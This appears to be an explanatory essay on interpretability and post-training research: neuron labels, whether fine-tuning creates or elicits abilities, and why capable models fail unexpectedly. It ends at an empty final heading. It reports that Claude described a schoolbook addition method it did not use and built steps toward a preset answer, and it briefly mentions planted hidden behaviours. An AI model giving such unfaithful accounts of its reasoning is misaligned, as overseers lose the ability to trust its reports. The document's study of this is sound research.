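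The late-2026 results on neurons look like substantial progress, mainly in labelling, even if the true share of neurons with a single job turns out to be well below 90%. Researchers can explain single answers to simple prompts, but this takes hours of work. Tigges and colleagues predicted when a neuron would fire on new text, not what the model would say. The 12% to 15% success rate in Anthropic's game is probably a fair indication of how often present tools reveal something about a model's behaviour that nobody already suspects.

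More labels could still help with the rest. Cammarata argues that understanding compounds, because each neuron people understand limits what its neighbours can be doing, much as each solved clue helps with a crossword. He calls it highly speculative that this might be most of what interpretability needs. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* provides a little evidence for the idea, as neurons helped an investigator find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. But the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

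The argument over the 90% should be fairly easy to settle. Researchers would have to agree beforehand on what counts as one job and how weak an activation to include, then have people label neurons from trained and random models without knowing which are which. If the random units scored nearly as well, the dead salmon problem would apply here too. inneratom-ai say they are preparing a labelling study of Cammarata's claim.

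Harder tests are needed to settle how useful the labels are. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another LessWrong post, proposes asking whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. It suggests testing this on texts unlike ordinary documents, such as gibberish, new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and attempts to trick it into breaking its rules.

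A test of Nanda's worry could go further and plant a behaviour that appears only when two unrelated topics occur together. One team would get the neuron labels, the other would get only the model's outputs, and both would try to identify when the behaviour appears. If the team with labels found the combination much more often, that would support Cammarata's hope that legible parts lead to a legible whole. If both teams missed it, developers would still be unable to predict what the model does with an unfamiliar request, even if the neurons are as clean as he says.

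## Whether fine-tuning creates general abilities or brings out existing ones

Developers can be as unsure of what a model can do as of how it does it. If a pretrained model solves a type of problem once in 50 attempts, someone who tries it once will probably conclude that it can't solve such problems. If fine-tuning then raises its score, the training may have taught the model something new or brought out an ability it already had. Researchers call the latter elicitation.

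If fine-tuning mostly brings out existing abilities, then pretraining largely determines how general a model can become, and the model's opacity hides which abilities it has. A developer could spend months fine-tuning a model that lacks the ability she wants, or release one with an ability that somebody else later brings out with little effort. If fine-tuning can create general abilities, she has another chance to add them after pretraining.

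*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues against equating supervised fine-tuning with eliciting existing abilities and reinforcement learning with creating new ones. Both methods are ways of changing a model's weights, whereas elicitation and creation are claims about what the model can reach before and after the change, so either method might do either.

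### What each method rewards

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, writes the loss for supervised fine-tuning as

loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is a prompt, *y*ᵢ is the example answer to it, and *p* is the probability the model gives to that answer. The loss falls only as the example's wording becomes more likely. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 + 25?" and the example answer is "The total is 42." Even if the model would have correctly replied "42", training still changes its weights to make "The total is" more likely. Training on examples also has advantages, since every token of the example helps correct the model, and whoever wrote it may know things the model doesn't.

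In reinforcement learning with a mechanical check, training tries to raise

*J* = average of *r*(*x*, *y*), with each *y* written by the model itself

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set the reward *r* to 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Any wording and any method that reaches the right answer earns the reward, but the model learns only from its own attempts. A common algorithm called GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same problem and gives each one an advantage:

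*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / (*σ* + *ε*)

Here *m* is the average reward in the group, *σ* is the standard deviation, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two attempts out of eight succeed, *m* is 0.25 and *σ* is 0.43, so each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns nothing from rewards on problems just beyond its reach.

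The chance that a group of attempts contains a success depends on how often the model can already solve the problem. If it succeeds on average once in 50 attempts, a group of eight will contain at least one success about 15% of the time. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the figure is less than 0.1%.

### Training on one rule, testing on another

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on an open model with 11 billion weights that handles text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to follow a route using compass directions, and the test used "left" and "right". The researchers also changed the images between training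 and testing, from black cards to red ones and from routes in New York to routes in other cities.

| Changed condition | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New direction words, in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Red cards, in pictures | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Other cities, in pictures | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

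The figures for direction words are accuracy per step. In every case, supervised fine-tuning made the model worse and reinforcement learning improved it.

The paper's title claims more than the study shows. The study covers one model and two tasks, and the gain on new card values is small. The gain also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. On changed rules, it was 0.48 percentage points with one round of checking and 5.99 with ten. Reinforcement learning also needed some supervised fine-tuning first. When Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the base model, every run failed, because the model's replies were so long and rambling that the checker couldn't extract an answer. When they started from a model with too much supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning couldn't undo the damage.

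The difference may come from the examples as much as from the method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes it to the training data and tries to close the gap by filtering the examples for supervised fine-tuning. But in the card game, both methods trained on a single rule, so nothing in the data contradicted the assumption that a jack is always worth 10. One plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens the model's own approaches when they succeed, and the pretrained model already had some ability to read a rule from the prompt and apply it. Before any training on the navigation task, it got 81% of steps right with the unfamiliar direction words. If this explanation is correct, reinforcement learning generalised well partly because it brought out an ability the model already had.

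### Counting attempts

A model's first-try score can't show whether training taught it a new ability or brought out one it already had. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on any given attempt. It scores about 2% on its first try, but its chance of solving a problem at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If reinforcement learning raises its first-try score to 60%, the training could have just brought out an existing ability. Another base model might solve 2% of the problems every time and the rest never. It would also score 2% on its first try, but more attempts wouldn't help, so training that raised its score to 60% would have to teach it something new.

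Yue and colleagues therefore compared models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. They tested models on maths, coding and visual problems, using open models with 7 to 32 billion weights for maths. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models on the first try, in one case by nearly 30 percentage points. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva maths problems, one 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. During one training run, first-try accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

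The fall probably happens because training favors methods that usually work, so methods that only occasionally succeed become rarer. Yue and colleagues attributed part of the fall to reduced variety in the model's answers. Raising the randomness of the trained model's output helped a little, but the base model still did better.

Lucky guesses complicate the comparison. Yue and colleagues used AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guesser would find the right one within 256 tries about 23% of the time. They checked for this by reading a sample of the solutions. The base model had answered 25 very hard questions from an easier set, and 24 of these had at least one solution with sound reasoning. On AIME, the same was true of 5 out of 6 questions. The coding results are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass all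 its tests by luck.

They found a different pattern when a model trained on long solutions written by a stronger model, a form of supervised fine-tuning called distillation. The distilled model beat its base model however many attempts the two were given, which suggests that it had learned methods the base model lacked. This result can be reconciled with Chu and colleagues' findings because the two studies measured different things. A model can learn something new from a teacher's examples and still apply it too narrowly, while reinforcement learning can make a model much more reliable across many settings at something it could already do.

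Later work has reproduced the basic result. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and its trained version solved 19, so the team cancelled a longer training run. Thirty problems are too few to rule out a modest gain, and the team limits its conclusion to its own training recipe.

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) adds that separate reinforcement learning runs on the same base model improve many of the same problems, as one would expect if the base model largely determined the gains. Yet measures of how close the base model was to solving a problem accounted for less than half of the predictable changes from training. Models that had already gone through training predicted the gains better. A developer may therefore learn more about a base model's potential by fine-tuning it than by testing it beforehand,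 but fine-tuning is expensive if the model turns out to have little potential.

### When reinforcement learning adds something

Other researchers think these results reflect the limits of particular training recipes. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues left this possibility open. When they increased the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, the trained model did slightly better when allowed many attempts at a problem, though the base model still eventually overtook it.

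Results may also differ for tasks with many steps. *KARL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train agents that search for information. After three rounds of training, the best of the trained model's two attempts beat the best of the base model's sixteen, and *KARL* presents this as evidence of new ability. Sixteen attempts are too few to show this, though. A base model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen attempts, and a trained model needs only a 34% success rate to match that in two. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, base models often caught up only after far more attempts.

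Cai and colleagues got clearer gains by changing what the model practises on. They gave five open models of about 7 or 8 billion weights 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. They then trained each model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability, before continuing with reinforcement learning. They did this for three rounds. The share of test problems solved in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, 226 of the 538 problems that had been out of reach became solvable. However, 350 problems were still out of reach after training, so the models must have lost the ability to solve 38 that they could solve before.

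This is good evidence that fine-tuning as a whole can extend a model's abilities. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning alone can do so, because some of the new methods came from the teacher. Whether a problem counts as "out of reach" also depends on the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time, so some of the 226 may have been rare successes that training made more common.

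In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) built their own base models to avoid uncertainty about what the models already knew. They pretrained these models, which had 100 million weights, on artificial arithmetic stories that needed 2 to 10 operations, and counted an answer as right only if the steps were right too. Reinforcement learning on any range of problems improved first-try scores on stories of this length, but it never increased the share that the model could solve in 128 attempts. On longer stories, reinforcement learning increased that share by up to 42 percentage points when it used problems of 11 to 14 operations, slightly harder than those in pretraining.

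A similar experiment varied the setting of the stories. Pretraining included problems of every length in one setting, such as a zoo, but only the simplest problems in another. If the other setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, later reinforcement learning couldn't make the model good at it. With 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-step problems there. The models are tiny and the stories artificial, so the 1% figure probably doesn't apply to commercial systems. But the experiment shows how both sides can be right. Reinforcement learning refined what pretraining had covered well, extended what it had covered partly, and did nothing for what it had left out.

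*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) sorts tasks by what the model can already do. If a model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning can make them more frequent. If it has mastered the steps but almost never puts them together, the obstacle is composition. If it lacks some of the steps, it must first learn them, usually from examples.

Having to combine steps can severely hinder reinforcement learning. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, independently. It will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so a group of eight attempts will contain a success less than 1% of the time. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it will solve the problem 11% of the time, and about 60% of groups will contain a success. In this example, more practice on single steps produces enough successes for reinforcement learning to work.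 But in tests on three small language models, Qu found that some could carry out every step reliably and still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of examples that combined the steps fixed this.

A theoretical result raises a similar concern. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from whether outcomes are right may need exponentially many attempts to improve significantly on the base model. For example, suppose a task requires 30 choices between two options and gives a reward only if all are right. Random guessing would take about a billion attempts on average to earn the reward. Real problems are usually easier because a pretrained model rarely starts from guesswork.

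The idea that a base model "already" has an ability is also harder to defend for long tasks. If a model wrote each line of a 76,000-line proof correctly 99.9% of the time, it would write the whole proof without an error about once in 10^33 attempts, which is too rare to count as an existing ability. Qu therefore defines what a model can reach in terms of a feasible number of attempts, so the boundary between teaching an ability and eliciting it depends on how many attempts are feasible.

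### What changes inside the model

Researchers can also tell the difference by examining the model's internal mechanisms. They should find new mechanisms if fine-tuning created the ability, and more frequent use of existing ones if it brought the ability out.

Early studies mostly found that fine-tuning relies on mechanisms the model already has. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) summarises two from 2024. Jain and colleagues studied small artificial tasks and argued that fine-tuning puts a thin wrapper around abilities from pretraining. Prakash and colleagues studied how models keep track of which object is where, and found that fine-tuning strengthened the existing mechanism. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the related surface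 alignment hypothesis, that supervised fine-tuning mainly teaches a style. Its supporters point out that about 1,000 good examples can turn a base model into a usable assistant.

Newer studies suggest that researchers who look for a new ability where the weights or activations have changed most could be looking in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned versions of models with 1 to 32 billion weights and found that the changes were concentrated in the final layers. But when they trained only the middle layers of a 7-billion-weight model on school maths problems, it scored 37.5%, compared with 28% when they trained all the layers. Li and colleagues, who studied models with 124 million to 7 billion weights, also found that the layers that change most are mostly not those that matter most for the task.

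How much fine-tuning appears to change a model depends on how the change is measured. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared its activations before and after by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity never fell below 0.96. But when Chopra passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, the similarity of the resulting features fell as low as 0.557.

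These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Two activations of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length, which is enough to switch many features on or off. The features are also an imperfect guide to what the model represents. The starting model had already been instruction-trained, so the study doesn't show what fine-tuning does to a base model. It does show that a finding of almost no change can be an artefact of the measure.

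Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They studied nine pairs of models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, each pair made up of a base model and a version trained to reason at length. They used a sparse autoencoder with a very small dictionary to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 types, such as checking an intermediate result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they then found a direction that made the base model behave that way when added to its activations.

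Finally they built a hybrid. The base model wrote the answer, but the reasoning model ran alongside it. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which type of reasoning was due, and the researchers added the corresponding direction to the base model. They measured success by the share of the gap that the hybrid closed:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

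On one set of school maths problems, for example, a 32-billion-weight base model scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the gap. Across three maths benchmarks, the average recovery was about 76% for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for models distilled from a stronger one. In the reinforcement learning group, the hybrids used the directions on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. With random directions instead, the hybrid did worse than the base model alone.

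Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning methods it already has, whereas distillation adds new methods or changes existing ones. Yue and colleagues reached a similar conclusion just by counting attempts.

However, the hybrid relies on a trained reasoning model to choose the moments, and knowing when to check a result or change course may be a large part of reasoning well. The evidence also covers only mathematics. The researchers acknowledge that the low figure for the distilled models might mean that the method failed to find the right directions. QwQ-32B, which went through both kinds of training, behaved more like the distilled models, with a recovery of about 20%. Many commercial models also go through both, so the 76% figure may not apply to them.

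### Facts that a model knows but can't use

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model memorise facts that were not in its earlier training data. But a general ability requires the model to use those facts in other contexts, which it often fails to do.

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights on biomedical and academic facts that the models mostly didn't know. For example, they taught the models that the gene IGFBP3 is active in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, then asked which drug targets genes that are active in the embryo. The models recalled at least 97% of the single facts, but on questions that required chaining two facts they scored 8% to 18% on the biomedical set and 5% to 8% on the academic one. They scored much higher, mostly around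 80% to 98%, on questions asking which item two facts had in common, because the answer was usually something they had memorised directly.

The failure probably happens because a model's layers run in a fixed order. To answer the question about the drug, the model has to get from "embryo" to IGFBP3 early enough for a later layer to look up the drug. If training has stored the first fact where only a late layer can retrieve it, the model gets it too late to look up the drug. Direct questions still work because they need only one lookup.

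Dai and colleagues tested this by copying the activations for the first item from one layer into another while the model answered, without adding any information. Chaining scores on the biomedical questions rose to between 32% and 54%. These figures are an upper limit on what moving information can achieve, because the researchers picked the most effective layers by checking which gave the right answer. Many chains still failed, so misplaced storage is only part of the explanation.

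The problem tends to persist because of how supervised fine-tuning calculates loss. Once the model gives the memorised answer a probability of 99%, the loss on that example is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, so further training on it changes almost nothing else. By then, the model may or may not have moved the fact to a more useful place. Dai and colleagues nearly doubled the chaining score on one family of models by adding a term to the training objective that pushes a middle layer's activations for an item towards those of a deeper layer.

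### Measuring how much training had to teach

Researchers can also ask how much information fine-tuning put into the model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a quantity for this:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the *i*-th training example just before the model trains on it, *n* is the number of examples, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. If the loss uses base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits.

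One way to measure what a model learns in fine-tuning is to imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who have copies of the same starting model. Alice has the questions and the answers, Bob has only the questions, and she wants him to end up with the same trained model as her. She sends the answers one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions, and both of them update their copies after each one. An answer the model expected takes few bits to send, and a surprising one takes many. The length of her whole message is the sum of the losses. Subtracting the bits the finished model would still need to encode the same number of new answers leaves the information that the model has absorbed and that helps with new cases.

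Suppose a model's loss starts at 1 bit per answer and ends at 0.1 after 100 examples. If the loss drops to 0.1 after five examples, the total is 5 × 1 + 95 × 0.1, or 14.5 bits. Subtracting the final loss over all 100 examples, 10 bits, gives an EDL of 4.5 bits. If the loss instead falls steadily, the total is about 55 bits and the EDL is about 45. The loss starts and ends at the same values in both cases, but in the first the model probably just learned which of its existing abilities to use, while in the second it had to learn a new one.

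If the answers are random, a model can memorise them all and EDL will still be about zero, because nothing it learned helps with new cases. A single example can have a large effect if it settles which task the user means. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example is enough to show which reply is wanted. If a task requires a model to see 50 separate concepts, it will need about 225 random examples on average to meet them all, so the information gained per example may rise before it falls. Donoway and colleagues think such a rise is a sign of teaching. They also recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, because models learn the required format early, which can look like progress on the task itself.

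The method is appealing because a developer can calculate EDL from ordinary training records without looking inside the model. But the result depends on the training algorithm, since one that learns slowly produces a larger sum even if the model already had the ability. The method also takes its new examples from the same source as the training data, so it can miss a wrong rule that works on that data. In the earlier example of choosing the larger of two numbers, a model that learned to repeat the second number would finish with a low loss and perhaps a low EDL. A developer could then wrongly conclude that training had quickly elicited a useful ability.

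### Whether practice at mathematics improves other skills

Much reinforcement learning uses mathematics and code because developers can check the answers automatically. If training on mathematics also made models better at law or at summarising a meeting, that would be a strong sign of a general ability.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tested whether training on maths affects other skills. Reinforcement learning on maths problems left scores on six non-mathematical benchmarks essentially unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning on maths lowered them by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. This supports part of Chu and colleagues' conclusion, since reinforcement learning did less harm, but it didn't improve the other skills.

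Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on sentiment, translation or question answering and found no transfer between unlike tasks, even when the tasks relied on some of the same parts of the model. When the overlap was large, training on one task could even make the model worse at another. The models were relatively small and were fully fine-tuned, which can overwrite shared parts. A larger model with more varied training might do better, but sharing parts is evidently not enough for abilities to transfer between tasks.

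Commercial models' scores have risen steadily across many fields, but this doesn't settle the question, because a model that gets better at both mathematics and law may have been trained on both. Habits sometimes spread much further than developers want, like the pirate talk in Goodfire's example, but a way of talking carries over more easily than skill at a new kind of problem.

A more decisive test would start with a large model whose pretraining data researchers can search, such as Apertus. Under Qu's protocol, they would first measure how often the model produces a complete, correct solution in many attempts, and how well it performs each step when given the rest. They would then predict which tasks reinforcement learning will improve, train the model, and see whether it solves problems that the base model can't solve with the same number of attempts. Tests in fields missing from the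 training mixture would show whether any new ability is general. It would also help to spend an equal amount of computation on extra attempts by the base model, since a method that only saves attempts is valuable but hasn't taught the model anything.

For the strongest commercial models, only the companies can run this test, because outsiders don't have the base models. Even the companies would have trouble interpreting a failure on a single step, since the model may lack the skill or the test may not elicit it properly. If such predictions worked on large models, developers could judge what fine-tuning has to build on without examining the model's internals. Otherwise, they would have to examine the internals or pay for the training run to find out.

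## Why capable models still fail in unexpected ways

A correct answer can mislead developers about the abilities fine-tuning has to build on. When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, for 36 + 59, it replies 95. If asked how it got there, it describes the method schools teach: 6 + 9 is 15, carry the 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the features behind the answer and found that the model had used a different method.

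When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for a sum near 92. A separate path works out the last digit. The model has memorised the addition table for single digits, and a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for a sum that ends in 5. The two paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

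In this simplified picture, the method works only if the estimate is off by less than 5. With an estimate of 89, the closest candidate would be 85, which is ten too low. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets the same answer, so a developer who trusted the model's explanation would blame the carrying and might fine-tune the model on carrying exercises, even though the error came from the estimate.

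The researchers also traced the longer conversation, in which the model explained itself, and found that the same features produced the 95. They point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic differently, through whatever weight changes improve its predictions. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, describes another maths example, in which Claude settled on the number a calculation should reach and then worked out steps that led to it.

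The unfamiliar method can still be a good one. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" active in tables of costs, astronomical measurements and academic citations. For example, the journal *Polymer* published volume 36 in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, Claude predicted 1998. Claude evidently reuses the same arithmetic in places where few people would recognise a sum.

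Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* and concluded that they represent numbers along a helix, a curve that circles as it rises, and add by manipulating it. On a spiral staircase with ten steps to a turn, the direction a person faces would give the last digit of the step number, and how high they had climbed would give its rough size. The two accounts may therefore overlap, but a developer can't assume that an explanation of one model holds for another.

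### Good forecasts without the law behind them

A model's strange method does more harm when the model is fine-tuned for a new kind of task. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton's laws later explained the ellipses and also made it possible to calculate what Kepler's geometry did not cover, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that predicts as well as Kepler has also learned something like Newton's law.

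They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. On solar systems it had never met, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast in which the planet stays where it is. They then fine-tuned the model to output the strength of the pull between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

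*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Finally, they used software to search for the formula that best matched the model's outputs.

The researchers did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five left out distance. To check that the law could be recovered, they also ran the search on the outputs of a simple method that received the true positions, velocities and masses. This time the search recovered Newton's law for all five samples.

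This comparison slightly favours the simple method, because the model had to infer the masses, and a planet's path barely depends on its own mass when its sun is far heavier. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including the true force at two moments of each test system in the fine-tuning data. Masses don't change within a system, so a model that used the inverse-square rule, under which doubling the distance cuts the pull to a quarter, could have worked out the other forces. They also pretrained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its predictions implied another meaningless formula.

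Every force in the fine-tuning data obeyed Newton's law, but the model still did not use that law to generalise. This is the ambiguity that D'Amour and colleagues described, in a case where the right answer is well known. The model probably failed because pretraining rewards only what helps predict the next token, and a model can predict an orbit from the shape of the ellipse without representing any force.

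A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained networks on move sequences from the board game Othello, then fine-tuned them to reproduce the board. The networks often produced incorrect boards that had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. They had retained the information needed for the next move but represented the rest of the board less precisely. Pretraining still helped a great deal. A pretrained transformer identified which player had more pieces on the board with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

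Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text must have included Newton's law many times. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the forces at ten of them, given as unlabelled numbers, and had to predict the other 440 forces. Under Newton's law, the force multiplied by the squared distance stays constant. In the example prompt, one force is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ at a squared distance of 728, which gives a product of about 0.0212. At the last position the squared distance is 657, so the force should be about 0.0212/657, or 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the models' predictions were poor. However, the test was small, the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

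One remedy is to build the underlying principle into the model. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues did recover the law of gravity from orbital data, using a network designed around Newton's laws of motion. This requires developers to know the principle already, and for abilities such as legal reasoning they usually don't. The test used by Vafa and colleagues has the same limit, since it compares a model with a rule that the tester has to supply.

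### One skull, two networks

The orbit experiment tests a model from outside, so it can't show what is wrong inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks small enough to inspect completely. Each takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, and running either network over every position draws the same picture of a skull.

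The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked among 15 variants. It draws a skull, which nobody had set out to make. The second network had the same layout but started from random weights, and was trained in the ordinary way to copy the skull. Because the only input is a position, the activations of every neuron can also be drawn as a picture.

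In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and particular neurons correspond to the eyes, the nose or the mouth. Changing one weight might widen the mouth or close one eye. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final picture. The network computes the two sides separately, and changing any weight distorts the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because pieces that ought to be independent interfere.

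A test of the finished pictures would score the bred network and the trained network equally, but the two respond differently to small changes in their weights. Small changes to the bred network tend to produce another plausible face, while small changes to the trained one produce a mess. Because fine-tuning changes weights, this difference could matter a lot for building general abilities.

The obvious objection is that the experiment was small. Each network learned one picture, in what the researchers call a "toy domain", and a single picture doesn't push training to store symmetry once instead of twice. A language model is trained on sums in millions of documents, so one shared mechanism might be the most efficient way to lower its error. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on trillions of skull images might unify the representation, and suggest testing this. The human visitors also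 brought their own taste for symmetry, and the trained network had no equivalent guidance.

The evidence for large models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but when asked to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 all three times. It seems to have used two separate ways of adding. GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed when the list contained words.

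Kumar and colleagues also cite Claude's method for 36 + 59 as a sign of patchwork. But Lindsey and colleagues, who described this method, also found evidence against patchwork in the same study. Claude used the same digit feature across many kinds of text. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the shared part of the circuit were active in all three languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, which suggests that larger models store more of their knowledge only once. On present evidence, the skull example is a good demonstration that networks with identical outputs can work very differently inside, but a weak guide to how disordered large models are.

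The hypothesis also predicts trouble at the edge of human knowledge, where training data is thin. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against a strong version of that prediction, at least in mathematics. But it doesn't show that Claude's internals are tidy, because a proof checker rejects bad attempts, so a model that fails often can still produce a correct proof.

### Right definitions, wrong examples

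Disconnected knowledge should also show up in conversation, when a model can explain an idea but not use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why exams work for people but can fail for models. A student who can define a haiku can nearly always recognise one, because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways, and a good question catches all of them. The same question is a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand haiku in the same ways. If they don't, a model can pass the exam without having the ability it is meant to measure. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

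"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from several companies on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time, but the models often failed to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. When they had to say whether something was an example, the reported failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where guessing would give 1, which means about 28% of the answers were wrong.

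In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't rhyme. People who get rhymes wrong don't usually fail in that way.

The researchers also had models produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judge whether it fit. The two answers conflicted about 32% of the time for GPT-4o, about 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 2% or less for two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek-R1 misapplied concepts about as often as the other models did. Training it to reason may have made it more consistent without making it much better at applying concepts it could define.

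The study has weaknesses. To address the worry that people might fail the same tasks, it gives examples of mistakes that no competent person would make, but it doesn't measure how people score. Some labels are also matters of opinion, such as expert judgements about which psychological biases appear in posts to an online forum. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the reported rates are weak evidence about current models.

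In February 2026, people online began asking models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that 42 of 53 models said to walk in a single run of a test by the company Opper, overlooking that the car has to get there too. A later preprint by Yubo Li and colleagues found that the short distance influenced six open models 8.7 to 38 times as strongly as the goal of washing the car. All of these models could presumably have explained what a car wash is for. The question is a trick of sorts, and IBM's commentators blamed its ambiguity as well as the models' reasoning, but few people would get it wrong.

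### Uneven agents

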